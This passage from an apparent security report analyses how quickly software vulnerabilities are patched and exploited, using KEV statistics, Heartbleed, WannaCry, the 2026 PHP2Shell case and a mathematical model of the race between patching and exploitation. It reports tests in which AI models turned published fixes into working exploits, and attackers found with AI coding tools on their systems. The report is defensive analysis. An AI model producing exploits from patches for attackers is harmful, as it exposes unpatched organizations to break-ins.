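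The median delay for all KEV vulnerabilities grew by five days, from 38 the year before to 43. Verizon instead compares the 43 days with an earlier figure of 32, but GreyNoise (2025), a security company that contributes data to the study, reported that the 32 days applied to edge devices, such as firewalls, which connect a company's network to the internet. The share of vulnerabilities fully remediated fell from 38 to 26 percent, and both percentages cover all KEV vulnerabilities.

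The relevant figure depends on the attack. The 26 percent is more worrying for a particular company, because someone trying to get in may need only the laptop in the cupboard. The share of open instances is more useful for estimating how many machines a widely available exploit could still reach.

### Earlier measurements

Verizon's 2024 report found that patching started much more slowly than the Qualys curve shows for roughly the same period. Organizations needed about 55 days to remediate half of the KEV vulnerabilities once patches were available. According to GreyNoise (2024), 85 percent were unpatched after 30 days. Zscaler's *Key Risk-Based VM Takeaways from the 2024 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* adds that 20 percent were still unpatched after six months and 8 percent after a year.

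In the Qualys data for 2023, only 35 percent of instances were open after 28 days. Part of the gap is probably due to the two studies counting from different dates. Counting from the patch's release includes the time before CISA listed the flaw, when many owners had no particular reason to hurry. The studies also used different records. Yet their results after a year are close, with 8 percent of instances open in one and 7 percent in the other, so the share still open after a year seems a more reliable finding than the time taken to patch half.

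*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) studied how quickly ordinary computers were patched against 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs, such as browsers and document readers. It used five years of records from 8.4 million machines running Symantec security software. Programs that updated automatically were patched significantly faster, as were computers belonging to security analysts. The median share of vulnerable machines patched by the time an exploit appeared was at most 14 percent.

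The study also found that 80 of the vulnerabilities were in code that two programs shared. The programs' makers released their patches a median of 11 days apart, and in the slowest case 118 days apart. A person could update one program and assume the flaw was gone while the other still contained it. Old versions that people had stopped using but never removed were also a danger, because an attacker could sometimes make the computer open them.

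Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, showed how quickly website owners patch in an emergency. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable at first. Two days after disclosure, the hundred most popular sites had all fixed the flaw, but 11 percent of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Patching then slowed, and almost two months later about 3 percent remained vulnerable.

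Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers tested whether the remaining owners hadn't patched because they were unaware of the flaw. They randomly split the contacts for about 150,000 vulnerable machines into two groups and emailed one group first. Before the second group got its email, 39.5 percent of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8 percent of the second. The email raised patching by nearly half, even though newspapers around the world had covered the flaw. Most of the notified group still hadn't patched, so ignorance was only part of the problem.

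Heartbleed could expose the secret keys that sites use to prove their identity, and a thief could keep using a stolen key after the site installed the patch. Sites therefore also needed new certificates with new keys. Only about 10 percent of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14 percent of those reused the old key, so a stolen key would still work.

### Software that updates itself

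Shevlane and Dafoe's optimism about distributing patches fits software that one company can update for everyone. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Dübendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared four browsers using records from Google's web servers. Chrome downloaded and installed updates without asking, and 97 percent of its active users had a new version within 21 days of its release. Firefox, which asked users to approve an update, reached 85 percent in the same time. Apple's Safari reached 53 percent, and Opera, which made users reinstall the whole browser, reached 24 percent.

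One of the researchers worked at Google, and the records cover only people who were browsing the web, so they omit computers that stayed switched off. But the differences between the browsers are far too large for these limitations to explain. Similar users with a similar task updated four times as often when the software installed updates itself.

Organizations also patch faster where they can automate. Across 52 well-documented KEV vulnerabilities, Qualys found that the median time to close a flaw in software on laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days, even when the flaw had more than 12 million instances. For servers and network equipment, the median was often several months, including 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software and 232 days for one in Cisco's network operating system. The 52 cases were not randomly selected, but the contrast is hard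 to explain by a general limit on how fast organizations can patch.

How quickly phones get fixes is less clear. Apple, which controls both the device and its software, reported in January 2025 that 68 percent of iPhones using its App Store ran iOS 18, four months after its release. Small security updates may spread faster, because some people avoid major new versions like iOS 18 that change how the phone works. On Android phones, a fix often has to pass from Google through the phone's manufacturer, and sometimes the mobile carrier, before an owner can install it, which is more like the chain of dependent libraries than like Chrome.

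Cloud services can do better than any of these because the user has nothing to install. When a company fixes its email service, every customer uses the repaired version the next time they connect. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, fixed Heartbleed on its servers the week before the public announcement, and its customers didn't have to do anything. But a business that rents a bare server in a provider's data center usually has to patch the operating system itself.

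Much of the software that people use every day therefore gets patched within days or weeks. The Qualys curve drops steeply in the first month and then flattens because it combines this software with systems whose owners have to schedule each update.

### Why organizations wait

A company's server usually supports other programs, some of them written by people who left years ago. Before updating it, staff install the patch on a test copy and check that those programs still work. Then they wait for a change window, a scheduled period when they may change the system, such as the early hours of a Sunday. Monthly windows add about two weeks on average, just as monthly release dates do. A patch that fails its tests may miss a window and be delayed another month. Factories and hospitals have further reasons for delay.

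Sometimes nobody knows that the vulnerable software is there. Qualys lists forgotten servers, remote laptops and unclear ownership among the causes of slow patching, but this is its own interpretation, since its records contain dates and not reasons. Libraries are especially hard to find. Sivesind (2026), in *Verizon DBIR 2026*, quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck on Log4Shell, the flaw in the logging library Log4j. He argues that the obstacle was finding the library among thousands of dependencies, never speed. Teams that restricted outgoing network traffic gained time to look for it. His company sells tools for finding such libraries, but the Maven studies support his description.

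Updates can also crash the computers that install them. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so when it failed to read the file properly, Windows crashed too. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

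The faulty file contained new instructions for detecting attacks and did not patch a vulnerability. Customers who had chosen to stay one version behind received it anyway, because that setting applied only to the Falcon program itself. The case supports caution about automatic updates in general, but it is not evidence that delaying security patches would have protected anyone. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages, so that a fault appears on a small number of machines first. This takes longer than releasing to every machine at once, but it can still reach most of them within days.

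An administrator also has personal reasons to delay an update. Everyone will know who decided to install it if it stops the payroll system, while after a month's delay there is a good chance that no attacker will have found the server and nobody will have noticed the wait.

A run of outages in November 2026 revived the argument about whether hurried patching does harm, though most of the known causes had no clear connection with security patches. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press on failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. They noted that organizations are racing to patch flaws found by AI and that this can cause glitches. JPMorgan Chase blamed its outage on a software bug, and Apple blamed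 an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack.

Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The defect did not cause a global failure until November, so a week of testing before installation might well have missed it. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, so it may not have been a security patch, and the company said that AI had not caused the outage.

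Only the NSA's outage is directly linked to patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that an internal network for classified information went offline on November 17 during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that staff had been patching systems after October's alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. That same day, US cyber authorities urged organizations to install an update for a newly discovered flaw in Java.

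## Attacks on flaws that already have a fix

An administrator who leaves a patch until next month risks an attack on the server before then. This risk is usually small, because most flaws are never used in a reported attack. But it is high for a small number of flaws, and releasing the fix can increase it.

### Why a fix also helps attackers

An attacker who compares Unpack 2.4 with 2.3 no longer has to search the whole library for a flaw that may not exist. The announcement usually also lists the affected products and how much damage the flaw could do. Owners need that information to decide how quickly to act, and developers can't give it to millions of owners without giving it to attackers too.

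Hiding the purpose of a patch would do little to stop attackers, who could still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, and it would give owners less reason to install the patch quickly. So developers usually release the fix and the details together, after a period of secrecy called an embargo. During the embargo, they may warn a few hosting companies and operating-system makers so they can prepare, though each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

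Exploit code has long appeared soon after patches. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the publication dates of 11,079 exploits with the dates of the matching patches. Of these, 14 percent appeared before the patch, 23 percent within a week after it and 50 percent within a month. Security researchers also publish exploit code, so the dates show when attacks became easier, not when they happened.

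After a fix is released, new attackers may also start using a flaw that others were already exploiting. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

### What "minus seven days" measures

Time-to-exploit is the interval between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw, and it is negative if the attack comes first. The average published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. It was five days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Kutscher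 (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the latest figure at an estimated minus seven days and concludes that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

Mandiant averages only flaws that it knows somebody attacked. Its data included 246 of these for 2021 and 2022 and 138 for 2023, out of tens of thousands of CVEs. The average also includes zero-days, without which it could not be negative. It therefore does not show that attackers reach most flaws a week before the fix.

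A few zero-days can outweigh many later attacks. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They attack eight of them 10 days after the fix and the other two 75 days before it. The mean time-to-exploit is

(8 × 10 − 2 × 75) / 10 = −7 days

but an owner who always patched within nine days would have been in time for eight of the ten.

Other measurements in this field have the same weakness. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 the time from a CVE's publication to its listing by CISA averaged 28.5 days, but the median was 5.0 days. A few slow cases raised that mean, and a few zero-days that attackers used in secret for months could lower Mandiant's.

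Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, are more common in Mandiant's real data than in the example. They made up about 62 percent of the exploited flaws in 2021 and 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Flashpoint, another security company, found nearly the opposite. More than 80 percent of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were n-days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. The proportion seems to depend heavily on which attacks a company sees. Flashpoint relied on its own records and CISA's KEV catalog, while Mandiant investigates break-ins and may see more of the skilled attackers who can find zero-days.

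Both companies find that attackers are getting faster. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports that the average fell from 745 days to 44. Some of that fall may be an artifact of how Flashpoint sorted the flaws. If it sorted them by year of disclosure, the averages for recent years leave out the slow cases, because attackers haven't used those flaws yet. This may not explain all of such a large drop, but the two averages are probably not comparable.

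### How many flaws attackers use, and how old they are

VulnCheck keeps a broader list of known exploited vulnerabilities than CISA does. It added 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) sorts the additions by how long the CVE had been public when the first evidence of an attack appeared. The top row of the table includes two flaws in each period that had no published CVE entry.

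| Time from CVE publication to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In both periods, more than 60 percent of the first known attacks came over a month after publication. Where a fix was available, an owner who patched everything within a month would have installed it before these attacks. Defenders are therefore better off than Mandiant's average suggests.

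The 29 percent in the top row also overestimates the share of zero-days. Garrity (2026) warns in *State of Exploitation 2026* that a flaw attacked on the day its CVE appears is not always a zero-day, and he told Infosecurity Magazine that the publication date is an imperfect guide to when defenders could have known. VulnCheck itself published the CVE entries for 81 of the 884 flaws. If someone requests a CVE for an old security camera flaw only after noticing attacks on it, the flaw counts as exploited on publication, even if the maker fixed it long ago. Google, which goes by the date of the patch instead, found 90 zero-days in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

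At the other end of the table, 111 flaws had been public for more than four years before anyone reported an attack. Some of these attacks may have started earlier and gone unnoticed until VulnCheck gained new sources in 2025, including its own decoy machines. But the table also leaves out many old flaws that are still under attack, because it counts each flaw once, in the year of its first known attack. A flaw that criminals began using in 2016 and still use doesn't appear in either column. The number of decade-old flaws under attack must therefore be higher than these figures suggest, though we can't tell from them by how much.

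Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck divides the 495 flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in the same six months and gets 1.4 percent, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023. This ratio only approximates the share of new flaws that attackers use, because 30 percent of the 495 had been public for more than a year. VulnCheck (2026) also tracked the CVEs of 2025 and found that attackers had used 1 percent of them by the end of that year. That share will grow as attackers start using more of them.

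The 256 flaws in the top row, which had a known attack by the day they were published, are about 0.5 percent of the more than 48,000 new CVEs in 2025. These figures count only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so the true shares are higher.

Those few flaws do a lot of damage. In Verizon's 2026 report, 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Kutscher gives almost the same share, 32 percent, for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and exploits had been the most common way in for six years running. Both figures combine n-days and zero-days, so patching could have prevented only some of these break-ins. VulnCheck found that 56.4 percent of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used first came to light through zero-day attacks. Prompt patching could not have saved the first victims of those attacks, but it could have protected later ones.

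### WannaCry, 2017

In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. About two months later, on May 12, a worm called WannaCry began using the flaw to spread, locking the files on each computer and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

WannaCry badly affected Britain's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not a specific target. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official review for Parliament, found that the attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of these trusts and 595 family doctors' practices out of devices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000.

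The other 46 trusts, more than half of those affected, suffered disruption but had no reported infection. Many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late on the first day, and staff went back to pen and paper.

Every infected organization had unpatched or unsupported Windows machines. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the existing fix could have been installed on them. It said that a minority ran Windows XP, the unsupported version that people often blame for the episode. The XP machines needed replacing, and the government had told trusts in 2014 that it was essential to have plans to do so by April 2015.

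NHS organizations had also been warned to patch, in critical alerts that NHS Digital sent in March and April. But NHS Digital could not order a trust to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the advice. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

WannaCry stopped locking the devices it infected that evening because a security researcher activated its "kill switch", not because organizations had patched. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in two regions that NHS England thinks WannaCry hit early in the day, before the kill switch was activated. Over the next four months, officials identified 92 more organizations whose systems were contacting WannaCry's web address, and some of these had probably been infected after the worm had become harmless. The damage could easily have been greater, but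 the auditors found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organizations.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP. In October 2026 its developers prepared emergency fixes for two critical flaws that, together, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The pair became known as PHP2Shell. The developers set the release for 14:00 UTC on October 21.

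Knowledge of the flaws spread before the fix was released. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from several security companies, including one from Amazon. One of Amazon's decoy machines recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the fix, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Demonstration exploits were circulating about 12 hours before the release, and more attempts followed that morning, apparently from several attackers.

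Many organizations chose not to wait for an attack. Websites went into maintenance mode and Japanese banks went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Soon after the fixes came out, the hosting company DreamHost reported that it had updated its entire network. But many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

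The mass break-ins many people expected did not happen in the first days. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no widespread exploitation on October 26, although decoys run by a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests. Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn its statement that PHP2Shell was behind an attack on a European government agency. The clearest successes were on decoys that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack.

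Later reports describe a small number of real victims. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote on October 29 that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, had found records of a campaign it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers started from a list of about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed it by country and software version to 240 targets, and broke into 24 of them, mostly on October 23 and 24. (Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) puts the number at 25.) Two of the machines appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

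On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only installed a hidden program that would let them back in. A patch closes the hole an intruder used, but it doesn't remove what the intruder left behind. Victims who updated a few days later may therefore still have had a compromised firewall, and such a quiet intrusion can go unreported for months.

These firewalls, like the factory controller that contains Unpack, needed an update from their own maker. Dream has not named the maker, so it is unclear whether the update existed at the time of the attacks.

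PHP2Shell did little harm, probably more because its flaws were hard to exploit than because owners hurried to install the fix. Patching and shutdowns surely protected some sites, but the millions of early attempts also failed against servers that nobody had patched. Tsai quotes one explanation, that the attack works much better on a quiet test machine than on a busy website, where other visitors' requests interfere with it. WannaCry, by contrast, worked on so many ordinary Windows machines that it could spread without human help.

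A better exploit could have changed the outcome. According to SC Media UK, the security company Trail of Bits had a private one within days, and its chief executive said it worked on normally configured servers under load. If a criminal group had built the same exploit, owners who were slow to patch would have been in serious trouble. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

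The case also shows how much time-to-exploit depends on its definition. It was minus four days by CISA's standard, which includes failed attacks on decoys, but about plus two days when measured from the fix to Dream's reported break-ins.

### Whether AI has sped up exploitation

The main breach statistics are too old to settle this. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Mandiant's cover 2025, so both predate Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became a direct result of AI, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

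AI was already adding to the supply of exploit code by then. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs published in 2025, 16.5 percent more CVEs than the year before. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. About a fifth of the year's flaws had some exploit code, but attackers used only about 1 percent of all the year's flaws by the end of 2025. Most of the other flaws with exploit code were evidently not worth attacking, or the code was useless.

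The median time from a CVE's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. However, VulnCheck found that the number of exploited flaws grew by only 10 percent over the previous six months, while the number of CVEs grew by 45 percent. It also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general.

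VulnCheck describes early exploitation as steady because attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in its comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. That total appears to combine attacks on or before publication with those in the following month. Attacks that used AI to turn a published fix into an exploit would appear only in the second group. That group contained 80 flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the rate.

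We would expect this increase if AI were shortening the time from fix to exploit, but it is weak evidence of that. Six months is a short period, and a third of the flaws added in that time, more than usual, were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. The increase could also have come from a change in attackers' interests or in which attacks were reported. The counts also don't measure what exploits cost to make. Cheaper exploits could matter as much as faster ones, because they would make it worthwhile to attack flaws and victims that attackers used to ignore.

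PHP2Shell was a harder test because both defenders and attackers had strong AI models by October. On October 26, Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the entire industry was "throwing their token budgets" (their AI spending) at the flaws, but that there was still no reliable exploitation of servers in general. Five days of effort with AI had produced no public exploit that attackers could use everywhere.

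The campaign that Dream uncovered was narrower and succeeded sooner. The attackers adapted their exploit to particular versions of one firewall and were breaking in within about three days of the fix. Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code installed on their systems, and Greig adds that they had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream sells its own AI security product, and the presence of these tools doesn't show how much of the work they did or how long it would have taken without them. Whatever the tools contributed, an owner who patched monthly would have been too late.

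## A model of the race between patching and exploitation

The owners of the 24 hacked firewalls lost a race that lasted about three days. The outcome of such a race depends on how long it takes to write a patch, to install it and to write an exploit. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, models these three delays mathematically to see where faster technology would matter most. Lohn and Jackson wanted people who argue about AI and cybersecurity to state their assumptions in numbers, and did not expect the model to give precise predictions.

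### The three delays

The clock starts when a flaw becomes public. Lohn and Jackson concentrate on flaws that have no patch at that point, which made up 22 percent of Li and Paxson's sample. The share of these flaws that have a patch after t days is

D(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

This is a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for how long something takes to happen. The scale, 18.2 days, is the time by which 63 percent of the flaws have a patch. Half of the patches arrive within about 10 days and 86 percent within 60. The shape, 0.57, determines how a flaw's chance of getting a patch changes as the wait grows. If it were 1, a flaw that had already waited a month would be as likely to get its patch tomorrow as a new one. Because it is below 1, the chance falls over time. Lohn and Jackson take this decline to mean that developers prioritize newly disclosed flaws, but the curve would look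 the same if some flaws were harder to fix.

Once a patch exists, the share of machines that have installed it after t days is

I(t) = 1 − e^(−βt), with β = 1/144 per day

In the model, about 0.7 percent of the machines that are still unpatched get the patch each day, so half have it after 100 days. Lohn and Jackson took that figure from *The Attack of the Clones*, the study of Symantec's records. The study did not separate the time spent writing a patch from the time spent installing it, so the model counts some of the writing time twice. Lohn and Jackson expect the effect to be small.

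The third formula gives the share of flaws for which somebody has written an exploit:

E(t) = A × t^a × e^(−bt), with A = 0.135, a = 0.349 and b = 0.00079

The model's exploitation curve rises from 13 percent on day 1 to 52 percent by day 55 and 79 percent by day 365. These numbers come from a study of ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits. Lohn and Jackson found that a private exploit developer's records followed nearly the same curve. But they didn't know how many flaws the developer had decided not to exploit, so they chose the number that gave the best match. The agreement therefore supports the curve's shape but not its height.

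The curve is probably much too high for an ordinary flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study that found public exploit code for only 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs, or 4 percent. VulnCheck's figure for 2025 flaws was about a fifth. The formula is more believable for flaws that attract exploit writers. The curve also peaks on day 442 and then declines, which makes no sense for a cumulative share, since published exploits don't disappear, so it shouldn't be used beyond about the first 15 months.

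### Combining the delays

A machine's total wait is the time taken to write the patch plus the time taken to install it. A wait of 40 days could be 10 days of writing and 30 of installation, or 25 and 15. To find how likely a 40-day wait is, the model adds up the probabilities of all such combinations, an operation called a convolution:

h(t) = ∫₀ᵗ d(t − τ) × i(τ) dτ

Here d and i are probability densities, which give the chance per day that each delay ends at a given time. For installation, i(τ) = βe^(−βτ). Lohn and Jackson's printed equation instead uses D and I, the symbols for the cumulative shares. Read literally, it would produce a "probability" that grows without limit, but their text and graph make clear that they combined densities.

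Adding up h from day 0 to day t gives H(t), the share of machines patched by then. A machine is exploitable if it is unpatched and an exploit exists:

exploitable share = (1 − H(t)) × E(t)

The share of machines that are exploitable peaks at 41 percent on day 55, when 78 percent of machines are unpatched and 52 percent of flaws have an exploit. The share is lower before then because attackers have few exploits, and it falls afterward as more machines are patched. By day 365, 79 percent of flaws have an exploit but only 10.7 percent of machines are unpatched, so 8.5 percent of machines are exploitable.

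These results are averages for the 22 percent of flaws that become public before they have a fix, so they don't mean that attackers can break into 41 percent of the world's computers. If we set the writing time to zero for the other 78 percent of flaws, the same formulas give a peak of about 36 percent on day 45 and 6 percent after a year.

### Faster installation compared with faster writing

The policy brief that accompanies the model, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), compares several possible advances. The first five rows of the table show the brief's main scenarios, recalculated from the formulas. The last two rows combine faster installation with other changes.

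| Scenario | Exploitable share on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% |
| Installation five times faster | 10% |
| Exploits written instantly for every flaw | 60% |
| Patches and exploits both written instantly | 50% |
| Exploits written instantly, installation five times faster | 15% |
| Patches written instantly, installation five times faster | 2% |

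Faster installation helps far more than faster patch writing because the average delay is 144 days for installation and about 29 for writing. Making installation five times faster cuts exposure on day 100 to about a quarter of its original level, which the brief confusingly calls a 400 percent decrease. If AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, defenders would be worse off because they would still have to install the patches.

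The main bottleneck is not the same for all software, although Lohn and Jackson identified it correctly for their data. In the last row, where installation is already fast, instant patch writing cuts the remaining exposure from 10 percent to 2. A browser that updates itself already installs patches quickly, so writing them faster protects it much more than it protects a factory that waits for its annual shutdown to install them.

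### Which inputs are out of date

The exploit curve is the most outdated part of the model, because a delay it measures in weeks can now last hours. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview the fixes for 18 Firefox flaws. It produced working exploits for eight of them, or 44 percent, in about 12 hours. The 2022 formula takes 32 days to reach 44 percent. However, the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and an attacker would still need to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The result is also well short of the 100 percent in the instant-exploit scenario.

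Attackers can sometimes start writing an exploit before users can install the patch. The Firefox fixes had been public in Mozilla's source code for a median of 19 days before their release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such unreleased fixes into working exploits. Lohn and Jackson treat the time needed to write an exploit as independent of the time needed to write the patch, so their formulas can't represent an attacker who learns about the flaw from the patch.

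Installation is now much faster where it is automatic. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices. In the model, reaching 90 percent takes 332 days with β = 1/144. A device may still need a restart after it is offered the patch, but the service forces one on day 11, which is still far sooner than 332 days.

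The model's figures for patch writing have held up better. Among 365 exploited flaws whose first recorded fix came after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median delay of 13.3 days, compared with about 10 days in the model. Their evidence is thin because only 15.7 percent of the 3,758 exploited flaws they examined had a dated fix, and the date was often that of a Red Hat package, which can come months after the original project's fix.

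The 22 percent share of flaws that become public before a fix also looks reasonable. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, found that at most 17 percent of dated patches in any year came out after the public advisory. The 17 percent figure leaves out advisories with no recorded patch, which made up 70 percent of the total up to 2018 but only 6 percent in 2026. The 22 percent share could rise if overloaded maintainers let more disclosure deadlines pass without a fix.

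### Adding machines that never get patched

With enough time, the model's installation formula reaches every machine. It has no room for a discontinued router or a server that everyone has forgotten. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that some systems may never be able to install a patch, but they didn't give them a separate term. A simple extension, which is not part of their model, is to let p be the share of machines that never get patched. If a patch is available from the start, the share still unpatched after t days is

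U(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−βt)

The first part stays constant and the second shrinks. The table keeps β at 1/144 and compares p = 0 with p = 0.09, the share of known exploited instances still open after a year in the 2025 Qualys data.

| Never-patched share | Unpatched after 180 days | After 365 days | After 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 29% | 8% | 0.6% |
| p = 0.09 | 35% | 16% | 10% |

Machines that are never patched add little to the exploitable share at first, but eventually account for nearly all of it. Adding the same 9 percent to the full model raises the peak exploitable share only from 41 to 42 percent, but it raises the share after a year from 8.5 to 15 percent. Installing patches faster cannot bring U below p. Reducing p requires finding the forgotten machines and replacing or disconnecting those that can't be updated.

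Some of the 9 percent may still get patched, as happened in earlier years, so the true value of p may be lower. But p would be higher for a product whose maker never releases a patch.

### Fitting the extended formula to 2025

The 2025 data can also provide a newer value for β. Qualys found 35 percent of instances open on day 28. With p = 0.09,

0.35 = 0.09 + 0.91 × e^(−28β)

so β is about 0.045 per day, and the half-life of the patchable part is about 15 days. In the 2022 model it was 100. This isn't a clean measure of progress, because the two figures cover different kinds of flaws and count from different dates.

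The formula can then be checked against the other days on the curve. The first fitted column uses the equation above, which assumes that every instance was open on day 0.

| Day | Actually open in 2025 | Fit starting at 100% | Fit starting at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| 7 | 68% | 76% | 68% |
| 28 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 91 | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| 182 | 13% | 9% | 9% |

The first fit overestimates the share of instances still open on day 7 by 8 percentage points because it assumes that every instance was open on day 0. Only 86 percent were, since Qualys counts fixes made before CISA's listing as closed on day 0. Starting the formula at 86 percent gives a half-life of about 18 days and matches the day 7 figure. The first fit's error therefore reflects patching done before the listing rather than unusually fast patching in the first week.

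Excluding the 9 percent tail, owners closed about 4 percent of the remaining instances per day throughout the first month, but only a little over 1 percent per day from day 28 to day 182. A single exponential can't describe both periods, because the data combine software that updates itself with systems that wait for a scheduled update.

The choice of formula affects how large the permanent problem appears. Both fits put practically every instance still open at six months in the tail, but in the data only about two thirds belonged there. The number of open instances fell from 70.9 million on day 182 to 47.3 million on day 364, so many that looked abandoned at six months were just very late.

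The half-life of 15 to 18 days is already shorter than the 20 days in Lohn and Jackson's scenario where patches are installed five times faster. If a patch is available from the start, that scenario leaves 4 percent of machines unpatched after 91 days, whereas 21 percent of instances were still open in the 2025 data. Most of the remaining gain would therefore have to come from the slowest machines, because patching the quick ones even faster would hardly change the figure for day 91.

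### What the model leaves out

Attackers will not necessarily target every exploitable machine. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so they have to choose. If they choose easy targets, machines in the unpatched tail may face danger out of proportion to their numbers, but attackers who prefer valuable targets may never bother with a neglected computer in a storeroom.

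Lohn and Jackson also give every machine the same weight, whether it is a spare laptop or a hospital's main server. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), a game-theoretic model in which attackers respond to defenders' patching rules, partly corrects this. It multiplies the number of exposed machines by the share that attackers can reach, and doubles the result if they can automate the attack. If attackers can reach a tenth of 1,000 unpatched machines, the 1,000 count as 100, or as 200 if the attack can be automated. The formula excludes machines that attackers can't reach, but it still gives the hospital's server the same weight as the laptop if both are reachable.

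Compensating controls, which make a flaw harder to reach or exploit without removing it, have a similar effect. Qualys's example is a firewall that blocks the attack before it reaches a vulnerable web application. The instance stays open in the data and exploitable in the model, although the attack would fail. The machine is protected only as long as the firewall's settings stay in place.

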